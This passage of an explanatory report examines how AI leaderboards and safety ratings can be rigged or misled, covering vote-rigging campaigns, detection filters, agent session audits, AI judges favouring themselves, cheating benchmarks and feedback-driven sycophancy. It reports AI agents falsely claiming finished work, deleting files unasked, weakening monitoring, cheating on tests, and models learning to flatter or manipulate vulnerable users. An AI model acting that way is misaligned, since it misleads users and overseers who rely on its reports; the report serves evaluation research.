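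Filtering by user helped much less on BlenderBot 3's real ratings than in the simulation. A classifier trained to tell good messages from bad ones was 80.7% accurate without filtering and 82.0% accurate with it. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker labels gave 88.8%, even though the public had supplied more than 94,000 reactions. Crowdworkers had also labelled the test messages, which may have favoured the classifier trained on their labels. The small gain from filtering is plausible because the simulation assumed that half of all users were trolls, and the real share was probably much lower.

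### Who would rig a ranking

A troll on a demo mostly wants amusement, but some people can make money from a leaderboard. A high rank helps a developer win customers and investors, and outsiders can profit by betting on the rankings. Struct's *which company has best ai model end of 2025* shows about $6 million in bets by 12,396 traders on a question that Chatbot Arena's text scores would settle.

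Several teams have estimated how many votes a campaign would need to shift a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly a thousand could do so in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena. The study of dropped votes by a different Huang and colleagues cites an experiment in which a few hundred rigged votes, added to 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks. The numbers vary because only some models are nearly tied with their neighbours.

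*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated rigging on a dataset of more than 100,000 Arena votes and found that a campaign could still raise many models by two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes. With up to 10,000 votes, some models rose 15 to 20 places. The effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so Arena's main text leaderboard is much harder to move, but its size gives no protection beyond that proportional increase.

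None of these simulations shows how often rigging happens, and Fleisig and colleagues avoided altering the live rankings. But the simulations suggest that a safety leaderboard based on risky prompts would be easier to rig, because it would have only about 3% as many votes. If the number of votes needed to rig a leaderboard is proportional to its total votes, a campaign that needed 1,000 votes on the main leaderboard might need only about 30 on the safety one.

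A campaign could also raise a model's score with only honest votes, if its supporters keep asking the kinds of questions the model answers best. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by type and giving the groups equal weight, so that many similar questions can't dominate the score.

### Making bad votes harder to cast

Arena hides model names, which stops casual favouritism but works less well against determined people. Researchers have repeatedly shown that they can often tell which model wrote an answer. Hiding names also means visitors can't know in advance which companies will receive what they type, which may matter to a parent describing a child's illness.

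By 2025, according to Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Chatbot Arena also had bot protection, vote limits and a check for malicious users, and was adding login and reCAPTCHA (a test meant to distinguish people from programs). Bot checks stop crude automation, but in October 2024 Zhao and colleagues got automated test votes past the checks then in place. They cast only ties, to avoid favouring any model. A puzzle before every vote would make automation more expensive but would also put off honest visitors, on a site where most people already leave without voting.

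Vote limits force a campaign to use more accounts. If it needs 1,000 votes and each account can cast 20, it needs 50 accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the activity of ordinary users, for instance by setting it at the median. But about half of honest users would then reach the limit, even though Arena's FAQ invites people to vote as often as they like. Limits that rely on network addresses would also make a class of 30 students using compar:IA through one school connection look like one person voting 30 times.

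Limits are easier to enforce if everyone has to log in. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider this the most effective way to make each account expensive, especially if the site checks a phone number or an existing online account. They also warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. On a safety site, people are most likely to stop asking about suicide, drugs or a violent partner, and those questions are among the ones the site most needs. compar:IA has no accounts, so it has weaker protection against repeat voting.

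Another option is to give less weight to votes on repeated prompts, so that nobody can reuse one prompt for a whole campaign. This would also discount votes on questions that many people really ask, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol. A site could avoid this by reducing the weight only when the votes come from the same few accounts.

### Checking a voter's record

After collecting votes, a site can look for people whose choices are too unusual to be honest. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a test that uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary visitor is to make each choice, then multiplies the probabilities of all the choices one person has made. If ordinary voters choose a weak model in 20% of its battles, the probability that one of them would choose it in five out of five is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 in 10,000. The site then simulates many honest voters and flags the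 person if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters have a record at least as unusual.

By design, that threshold also flags about 1% of honest voters. With 100,000 honest voters and 100 hostile ones, it would flag about 1,000 honest voters, so even if it caught every hostile one, about nine in ten flagged voters would be honest. It is unlikely to flag someone who has voted only once or twice, because almost any record that short looks normal.

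In the researchers' simulations, the test caught crude attackers, but more careful ones could imitate ordinary voters by following the public rankings. Publishing slightly altered scores made the imitators easier to catch but the leaderboard less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish accurate rankings. Fleisig and colleagues recommend looking for people whose votes always help the same model, even in battles between other models. They acknowledge that a campaign spread across a group would still be hard to detect.

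Arena has used a filter for "statistically anomalous voting patterns" since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In January 2026 it also began applying its filters for data quality and for revealed identities more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly. The small change is mildly reassuring about the main leaderboard, but scores with fewer votes may move more, according to the same entry.

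Outsiders can't easily check which voters such a filter excludes. In its April 2026 policy, Arena promises to release a fraction of the site's data but doesn't describe the vote filters. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* had promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Publishing the exact thresholds would help attackers, but a site could still publish how many votes it removed and the scores before and after their removal.

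A filter based on ordinary voters' choices could also exclude people for being cautious. On Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals beat normal answers only 4% of the time. If a filter used that rate to judge votes, it would assign a probability of about 1 in 16,000 to someone sincerely preferring the refusal in three such battles, and the site might mistake that person for a saboteur.

### Test items with known answers

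A site can check raters' attention directly by mixing in items with known answers. In their work on BlenderBot 3, Ju and colleagues gave crowdworkers five conversations as a qualification test and hid another with a known answer among the real tasks. They discarded all the work of anyone who got the hidden one wrong.

Paid workers will put up with test questions, but volunteers may not. Someone clicking at random has a 3% chance of getting five two-option questions right. An honest person who gets each one right 95% of the time has a 77% chance, so requiring a perfect score would exclude nearly a quarter of the site's good raters. Many visitors would also see more test questions than real ones.

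Test items for general quality are at least easy to write. For instance, a site can pair a sensible answer with one about a different subject. Test items for harm are much harder to write because honest people disagree about what is harmful. If a site used the "lynching tree" conversation as a test item, the site would fail dozens of the 104 people who rated that conversation, whichever answer it treated as correct.

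An item about a clear factual danger has a different flaw. A pharmacist can say for certain that a dose is twice the maximum, but a parent who misses it may have read every word. The item would measure medical knowledge, which is useful when choosing people to judge doses but is weak evidence of whether a voter is careless. A better test of attention would be a question any reader can answer, such as which of the two answers recommends calling a pharmacist.

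### Ratings written by an AI tool

Raters who use a chatbot to choose their votes are harder to catch with test items, because the chatbot will usually pass. Their votes would also reflect the chatbot's preferences. GPT-4o rated ethical refusals much more favorably than Arena's users did, so a site with many AI-generated votes might wrongly report that the public had come to like refusals.

Programs that detect AI-written text cannot check votes, because votes contain no text. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs neither text nor known answers. The site labels the items with its own AI model, then measures how much a rater's labels have in common with other raters' labels beyond what the AI's labels can explain.

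Suppose Ana and Ben both read a set of 100 answers that the site's AI labels safe. Each marks 20 as harmful, and 16 of those are the same, so they agree on 92 answers. To estimate how often they would agree by luck, the site compares Ana's label on one answer with Ben's on another. Those labels match about 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Ana's score is the difference between the two rates, 0.92 − 0.68 = 0.24.

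Carl copies a chatbot that labels all 100 answers safe. He agrees with Ben on 80 answers, but his labels also match Ben's 80% of the time when the site compares their labels on different answers, so he scores zero. A random clicker also scores about zero, because his labels are no more likely to match Ben's on the same answer than on different ones. The method can therefore catch some careless raters as well as raters who copy an AI.

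The method works best if the site's AI model resembles the one the rater used. It requires that labels from people share more information than repeated labels from the same AI model do, and this held in tests on two sets of subjective labels with five common AI models. The method is weaker against raters who blend their own opinion with a chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues think that catching every such strategy might require checking many items against known answers.

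Battles on Arena don't suit this method, because each visitor usually judges answers to a different prompt. To use it, a site would have to give several people the same items, as TSArena does with its ready-made prompts. The method also treats raters as alike when it estimates how their labels should match, which can work against people who notice harms that most others don't.

### When the outliers are right

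Imagine 100 people rate 100 answers, and 20 of the answers contain an insult that only a small community recognises. The 10 raters from that community flag all 20. The other 90 raters see nothing wrong with any answer.

A filter that removes people who disagree with the majority on more than half the answers would keep the ten people, since they disagree on only 20%. But if it then removes individual labels that disagree with the majority, it deletes all 200 of their flags, and the site would report perfect agreement and no harmful answers. If the site had used only the 20 insulting answers, the first step would have removed all ten people. The most effective filter in the troll experiments similarly removes individual labels that disagree with its predictions.

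This example is invented, but the troll experiments suggest the risk is real. When half the simulated users marked everything unsafe, the filter that worked best caught 97% of the troll data, but more than half of the data it removed was good. A site that cares about rare harms should therefore review an unusual "harmful" label before deleting it.

Comparing the outliers with each other helps distinguish the ten raters, who agree among themselves, from people who click at random, who don't. Members of a coordinated campaign also agree, but their flags would mostly fall on one company's models, while the ten would object to the insult whichever model had written it. The site can check this because it knows which model wrote each answer, even though the raters can't see the names.

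If the flags depend on the content, someone should read the answers before the site discards anything. Ju and colleagues mention Wikipedia, where editors deal with vandalism themselves, as a possible model for letting trusted users judge disputed cases. To judge the insult, those users would have to include members of the community that recognises it, or the second review would repeat the majority's mistake.

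## Checking votes against session records, automated judges and fixed tests

Even honest, attentive raters can judge only what they see. Suppose the parent with the feverish child gives an agent a folder of clinic letters and asks for a chart of the child's medicines. The agent reports, "I checked every dose against the letters and, as you asked, removed the duplicates," and the parent is delighted with the neat chart. But the agent never opened two of the letters, the parent hadn't asked it to remove anything, and one of the "duplicates" was the only copy of a newer prescription.

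A vote would record only the delight. The parent could inspect every step the agent took, but there are many steps and few people check them. In the launch post for its agent leaderboard, Arena (2026) reports that agents on the site ran about 936,000 commands and wrote about 550,000 files in one week. It also describes agents that leave part of a job undone but present the job as complete, which it calls "bluffing."

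### The Arena Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, from October 2026, looks for failures of this kind in the records of 90,000 real agent sessions. In its guide to Agent Mode, Arena (2026) defines three of them:

| Failure | Definition | In the medicine chart example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | Going beyond the user's request or permissions | Deleting the letters |
| False attribution | Attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts | "As you asked" |
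| Deceptive completion | Claiming that a task is complete when it isn't | "I checked every dose" |

At launch, according to Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even frontier models had serious failures.

A person or a program has to decide which sessions contain a failure, and the definitions are open to interpretation. A user who types "tidy up this folder" has arguably given permission to delete duplicates. "Deceptive" suggests intent, but a log can show only that the agent's claim was false, and the agent may have lost track of which letters it had opened.

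Reading 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, so a program presumably did most of the labelling. According to its changelog, Arena already uses an AI judge to decide whether a failed command was the agent's fault. Its guide to the Alignment Index doesn't give an error rate for the labels, which matters a lot when failures are rare.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a rough idea of how rare serious misbehavior by coding agents is. The researchers used automated judges to review 8,600 real transcripts, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from their own coding agents. In 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent severely oversold its success, for instance by declaring unfinished work done. In 1.9%, it seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. Each model had worked on a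 different, non-random set of tasks, so the researchers warned against using the results to compare models. Arena avoids this problem by assigning models to sessions at random.

Sessions still differ in length under random assignment, and longer ones give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of an unauthorised action on each turn, about 1% of its ten-turn sessions and about 18% of its 200-turn sessions would contain one. Some Agent Mode sessions run to hundreds of turns. People tend to keep working with a useful agent and abandon one that isn't, so a failure rate per session could make the models they stay with longest look worse. Rates per turn, or separate rates for short and long sessions, would make the comparison fairer.

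### Scores from praise, complaints and corrections

Arena's main agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, relies mostly on how users react. Users work with one agent at a time, so they can't vote between rival answers. Arena instead combines four equally weighted signals from the sessions. Task completion comes from the user's final click on "approve" or "disapprove." Praise versus complaint compares messages like "looks great" with messages like "this is broken." Steerability depends on how often users have to correct the agent and whether its fixes satisfy them. Bash reliability measures how often the agent's commands fail through its own mistakes (bash is a program that runs typed commands).

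The medicine chart session would do well on all four. The parent approved the chart, praised it and corrected nothing, and the command that deleted the letters ran without an error.

For comparing models on ordinary satisfaction, the method is a good one. Let *Y*(*j*) be the outcome a session would have if model *j* handled it, say 1 if the user approves the work and 0 if not. With *K* models, the effect of using model *j* is

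E[*Y*(*j*)] − (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> E[*Y*(*k*)],

which is its expected outcome minus that of a model picked at random. Nobody can observe the same session with two different models. But because Arena picks the model at random, the sessions that went to model *j* should resemble all the others, and their average outcome is a fair estimate of E[*Y*(*j*)]. Without random assignment, a model that people saved for their hardest jobs would look worse than it was.

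Suppose users approve of three models' work 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The average is 70%, so the models' effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model with 90% approval is added, the average rises to 75% and the first model's effect falls to +5, though its behaviour hasn't changed.

Arena calls this method causal tracing. It depends on assumptions that real sessions may break, including that each session stays with the model it started with. According to Arena's guide, the system may switch models when a response looks likely to fail and leave the session broken. If Arena still credits the session to the original model, that model benefits from its replacement's work. If Arena excludes these sessions, it loses the ones in which the original model did worst.

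Another assumption is that the users who react represent those who don't. People who are thrilled or furious may click a button while the mildly disappointed leave, and the share who leave could differ between models. One session can also affect the next, since someone who lost a file yesterday may be harder to please today.

Arena's steerability signal was flawed until 30 September 2026 because it measured only how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it. Suppose agent A needs 10 corrections in 1,000 turns and fixes 5 of the mistakes, while agent B needs 100 and fixes 80. B would have scored 80% and A only 50%, although A left 5 mistakes unfixed and B left 20. Arena had assigned the tasks at random, but which mistakes needed correcting depended on the agent, so the two sets weren't comparable. A's corrections were probably about harder problems. The new version scores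 every turn it can, so an agent gets credit for being right the first time. In October, Arena made a similar change to the bash signal, which had ignored sessions without errors, and many models changed position.

An error like that could easily affect a safety measure too. If a site scored agents only on how well they apologised for and reversed unauthorised deletions, an agent that never deleted anything would get no credit.

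### Checking an answer's facts

Arena's factuality adjustment, from July 2026, deals with false claims in ordinary chat and web search answers. Arena takes a random sample of battles and extracts each claim that a web search could settle. AI search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena then corrects those probabilities using a set of claims it has already verified, and averages them for each answer.

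If the averages for two answers are *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, answer A gets

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/*T*</sup>)

of a win on facts. The constant *T* sets how much a given gap counts, and Arena chose it so that the results on facts vary about as much as the human votes do. With averages of 90% and 70%, and an invented *T* of 0.1, A would get 0.88 of a win.

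To combine facts with votes, Arena fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores to both, minimising

(1 − *w*) × (error in predicting votes) + *w* × (error in predicting results on facts),

plus a small term that keeps the scores stable. The weight *w* is 25%. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), this is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting people's preferences. The guide also admits that the checking is "very pedantic." Visitors see the adjusted ranking only if they switch it on.

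Arena checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. In text chat, answers averaged five claims, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors fell at random, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but voters still have many errors to catch. Accuracy was reasonably good on medical questions and worst on legal and government ones.

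As Arena gave more weight to factual accuracy, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points. Across all models, preference and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, which fits the earlier finding that voters miss factual errors. It may also mean that voters notice some errors and forgive them in otherwise useful answers.

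The adjustment might not penalise the wrong dose in the fever example. Suppose the answer with the dose makes five checkable claims and only the dose is wrong, so its average is about 80%. The other answer suggests phoning a pharmacist and makes no checkable claims. Under Arena's rules, if only one answer makes claims and they are true in aggregate, the two answers tie on facts. An average of 80% presumably passes, so the four harmless true claims would outweigh the dangerous false one. The search agents may not find an error anyway, because the dose is correct for the weaker syrup and they cannot look up which bottle the parent has.

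The adjustment also does not cover claims about the session itself. Arena's guide gives the example of a model that writes "I ran all tests and they passed" when it ran nothing. Checkers can detect this false claim from a log of the session, but not from a web search.

Arena (2026) has also experimented with a "Verify Claims" button that lets visitors check an answer's facts. This could help a parent who suspects a mistake, but votes cast after a visitor presses the button would no longer be an independent test of the automated check.

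### AI judges and their own answers

In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, the model, as judge, would choose them in about 68%.

Some of the gap may reflect good judgement. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that self-preference often grows with a model's size and capability, and that stronger models may give better answers. Earlier studies couldn't settle this because they relied mainly on subjective tasks, where nobody can prove which answer is better.

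Questions with a checkable answer help show whether an automated judge favours its own responses. If the judge rates its own correct dose above a rival's wrong one, it is right, even if most visitors voted the other way. Rating its own wrong dose above a correct one is an error but not necessarily favouritism, because a model that got the arithmetic wrong when answering may well get it wrong again when judging, whoever wrote the answer.

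For session labels, why a judge is more lenient toward its own model matters less than how that leniency changes the reported rates. Suppose two models each falsely claim to have finished the job in 4% of sessions. One of them is also the judge, and it catches 90% of the other model's false claims but only 70% of its own. The site would then report false-claim rates of 3.6% for the other model and 2.8% for the judge, and readers would conclude that the judge was more honest.

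The bias in labelling may be smaller than the 70% figure suggests, because picking a favourite answer depends much more on taste than checking whether a file disappeared. A claim like "I checked every dose" is harder to label, since a lenient judge could excuse a false one as loose wording. To reduce the bias, a site could have models from several developers label every session and ignore each model's verdicts on its own developer's agents. This wouldn't correct mistakes that all the judges share.

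People also need to read a sample of sessions, including some in which the judges found nothing. Suppose the judges flag 2% of 90,000 sessions and miss a failure in 0.5% of the rest. That makes 1,800 flagged sessions and about 440 missed failures. Reading 200 flagged sessions would give a decent estimate of the false alarms, but reading 200 unflagged ones would turn up only about one missed failure. Readers would need to go through thousands of unflagged sessions to estimate the misses well, and repeat the work whenever the judges changed.

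Leaderboards that began with votes are also starting to use automated scores. Since July 2026, Arena has published "AutoEval" scores, which it describes as calibrated, for models that are still waiting for enough human votes. Calibration can correct an average bias, but it may leave a bias towards one developer's models, or towards the ethical refusals that GPT-4o rated far more favourably than Arena's users did.

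### Fixed tests

Session records cover only the requests users happened to make. In a fixed test, every model gets the same requests, and the testers can include dangers that rarely come up in ordinary use.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a fixed test called the Safety Index on 1 December. The firm, which compares AI models, built the index from four public tests and one of its own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kind of harm. A test on self-harm, for example, might include a request for a method and a question about how to support a friend.

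The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. The formula determines how low a model that refuses everything scores. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals count twice as much as answers. With an ordinary average, that model gets 67 out of 100, the same as one that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones. With a harmonic mean, which is zero if either share is zero, the model that refuses everything scores 0.

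Artificial Analysis started with harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy because it depends too much on context. This makes the scoring easier to defend but excludes requests like the one about reading a partner's messages. A compliance rate measures only whether a model answered a harmless question, so if the fever question were in such a test, an answer with the wrong dose would count as a success.

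The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' services, and open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters, to imitate a motivated attacker. This is reasonable because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But the score would overstate the risk for a hospital that runs an open model behind a good filter.

Other fixed tests target agents. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, including one for cheating (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task). Cheating rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety has a similar test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports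 that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%.

Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb the cheating. That is useful for companies that deploy agents, but it also means that a test result depends on the instructions as well as the model. A model that cheats in half of a test's runs might cheat far less for a user who adds that sentence.

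| Evidence | What it captures | What it misses | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Which answer people prefer on questions they chose | Errors that read well, actions off the screen, harm to anyone but the voter | Careless or organised voting, a taste for style, who turns up |
| Session records | What the agent did, including steps the user never saw | Harm after the session ends, permission the user gave elsewhere, dangers that seldom arise in ordinary work | Labelling errors, biased judges, differences in session length |
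| Fixed tests | How every model handles the same requests, including rare and dangerous ones | Any danger the testers left out, and how real users would respond | Developers training for the test, models noticing that it is a test, the wording of the instructions |

### Comparing the rankings

A few models appear in several of these comparisons. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks 69 models on coding sessions and shows which agents people found most useful for that work in November 2026.

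| Model | Alignment Index, October | Coding Index, November | Gray Swan cheating rate | CheatBench cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Among the highest | 2nd | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Among the highest | 13th | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | Among the highest | Below 15th | 50.9% | 78% (listed only as "Grok") |

Claude Opus 5.5 does well by every method. Because the methods have different weaknesses, this agreement is better evidence than a high rank on any one of them. GPT-6.1 Sol's results are also consistent, since an agent can be honest about its work and still be worse at coding than a dozen others. An excellent coder that deletes files without asking is more worrying, and a leaderboard based on approval could easily rank it near the top.

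Grok 4.7 ranks among the best models for avoiding unauthorised actions and false claims in real sessions, yet it cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. The most likely explanation is that the tests offer chances to cheat that everyday work doesn't. Testers may leave an answer key where the agent can find it, while a user who wants a website built usually has no answer key. Grok could therefore behave well in ordinary sessions even if it takes a shortcut whenever one is available.

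The definitions also differ. An agent that copies a hidden answer and submits it has, in a sense, finished the task and might not have exceeded its permissions, so the Alignment Index could miss it. The labels could also be wrong. Test awareness is a less plausible explanation, because models that notice they are being tested would normally behave better in the test than in real use, and Grok behaved worse in the test.

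Fixed tests don't always agree with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test, so Muse Spark 1.3, the runner-up on CheatBench, was not among them. Any OpenAI model on CheatBench must have cheated at least 39% of the time, while GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time in Gray Swan's test. The two tests probably didn't cover the same OpenAI models, so some of that difference could be real improvement, but much of it may come from differences between the scenarios.

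With only 25 scenarios, small gaps in Gray Swan's results don't mean much. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others has a rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but Grok's 50.9% would take about 13 such scenarios.

Models' rankings also depend on which danger is tested. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led Arena's text leaderboard in November, came seventh on the Coding Index. It was the second most resistant model in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Attackers succeeded 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. For choosing an agent to read email from strangers, that result is more relevant than either leaderboard.

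Arena could better explain Grok's results by searching its session records for tasks in which a shortcut was available, such as a coding job with the expected test results in the same folder, and comparing how often each model took it. If Grok took the shortcut far more often than Opus did, the fixed tests would have found a fault that matters to real users but that the Alignment Index's three categories miss. If it didn't, the testers would have good reason to recheck how closely their scenarios resemble real work.

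## How developers use the ratings in training and release

Developers use ratings to change their models as well as to compare them. A mistake shared by a few thousand voters can therefore affect how a model responds to people who have never heard of the site.

### From a vote to a changed model

Training needs judgements on millions of new answers that nobody has voted on, so the developer first trains a preference model on the votes it has. This model takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer, even if no voter has seen it. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses to rank models, but here each score belongs to an answer rather than a model. If one answer about the child's fever scores 2 and another scores 1, the preference model predicts that 73% of voters would choose the first.

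The chat model then writes answers to a large number of prompts, the preference model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nothing in this process corrects the voters' mistakes, such as failing to notice a wrong dose.

Training can also turn a slight preference into a habit. Imagine that voters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 59% of the time. The preference model learns to score flattery higher by the logarithm of 59/41, about 0.36. A chat model that only maximised its score would then flatter every time. Developers usually hold it back by penalising changes from the original model, so that training maximises

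average score − *β* × (distance from the original model).

With the usual measure of distance, the best solution multiplies the original odds of flattering by *e*<sup>0.36/*β*</sup>. If *β* is 0.1 and the model originally flattered half the time, the odds become about 37 to 1, so the model flatters 97% of the time even though 41% of voters preferred the other answer.

### Training on judgements of harm

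In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, paid workers picked the more harmful of two answers, and Ganguli and colleagues trained a preference model to predict their choices. The training data came from 17,739 attacks on a large chat model whose only safety measure was a prompt containing 14 example conversations.

The researchers used the preference model in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chat model generated 16 answers to each message, and the attacker saw only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. In reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the chat model to produce answers that scored higher. Rejection sampling needs extra computation for every answer, while reinforcement learning needs it mainly during training.

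Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size. The attackers' own ratings support this. Those ratings matter because the preference model would naturally score highly the answers it had selected, whereas the attackers didn't know which kind of model they faced. Prompting a model with examples made little difference by itself. The workers' picks therefore made the models safer, at least against these attackers.

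Ganguli and colleagues thought the models with rejection sampling tended to be harmless because they avoided the question. The team had foreseen that a model could be harmless by refusing to help, so it had also trained the preference model on separate judgements of helpfulness, but this evidently didn't solve the problem completely.

Both methods still let through many harmful answers. In informal tests, the researchers got the model trained with reinforcement learning to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character. Their published data contained no attacks of this type. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so a small group largely shaped how the preference model scored harm. A public site could draw on far more people if it asked them about harm.

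### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how user approval can mislead training when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

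In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

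An invented example shows how this can happen. The main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

At 40%, it trails by 0.2, and training starts to reward flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account gives results for a version trained without the new thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much difference it made.

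OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and so had its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage, and the company had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so an update that had learned to flatter people would likely do well.

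OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add an optional trial for interested users in some cases, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a sensible aim but hard to measure, because a parent who gives a dosing answer a thumbs up doesn't yet know whether the advice was good.

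### Experiments on training with user feedback

Williams and Carroll had produced a more extreme version of this problem the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained chat models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

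An average over all users would hide this. If manipulation raised approval among the vulnerable 2% from 70% to 95%, overall approval would rise by half a percentage point, and an A/B test would show a small improvement. The experiment used simulated users and feedback designed to be open to gaming, so it shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in real products.

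In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study done at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three sets of human preferences to examine whether real voters reward flattery. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, and it matched people's labels about 92% of the time.

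In 12,759 examples from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable in the rest. When the two differed, voters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, the figure in the earlier example. The gap of 8.6 percentage points between the first two figures is modest, but it depended heavily on what the user had claimed.

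| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The numbers are percentage-point gaps, and a positive gap means raters tended to prefer the more agreeable answer. In the Community Alignment dataset, people from five countries compared four answers at a time.

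The bottom row is worrying for Arena, where voters tended to prefer answers that went along with this sort of claim, such as someone's insistence that a partner's odd mood justifies reading their messages. The gap on Arena also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, but it shrank among Anthropic's crowdworkers.

In these votes, people compared whole answers, usually from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't broadly teach models to flatter, because the effect is small overall and often largest when agreement is appropriate. That conclusion fits the three datasets combined better than it fits Arena. The researchers recommend that developers check how the votes divide on valid and invalid claims and rebalance the data before training.

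Replacing voters with AI judges wouldn't necessarily help. The same team trained a small Llama model using AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

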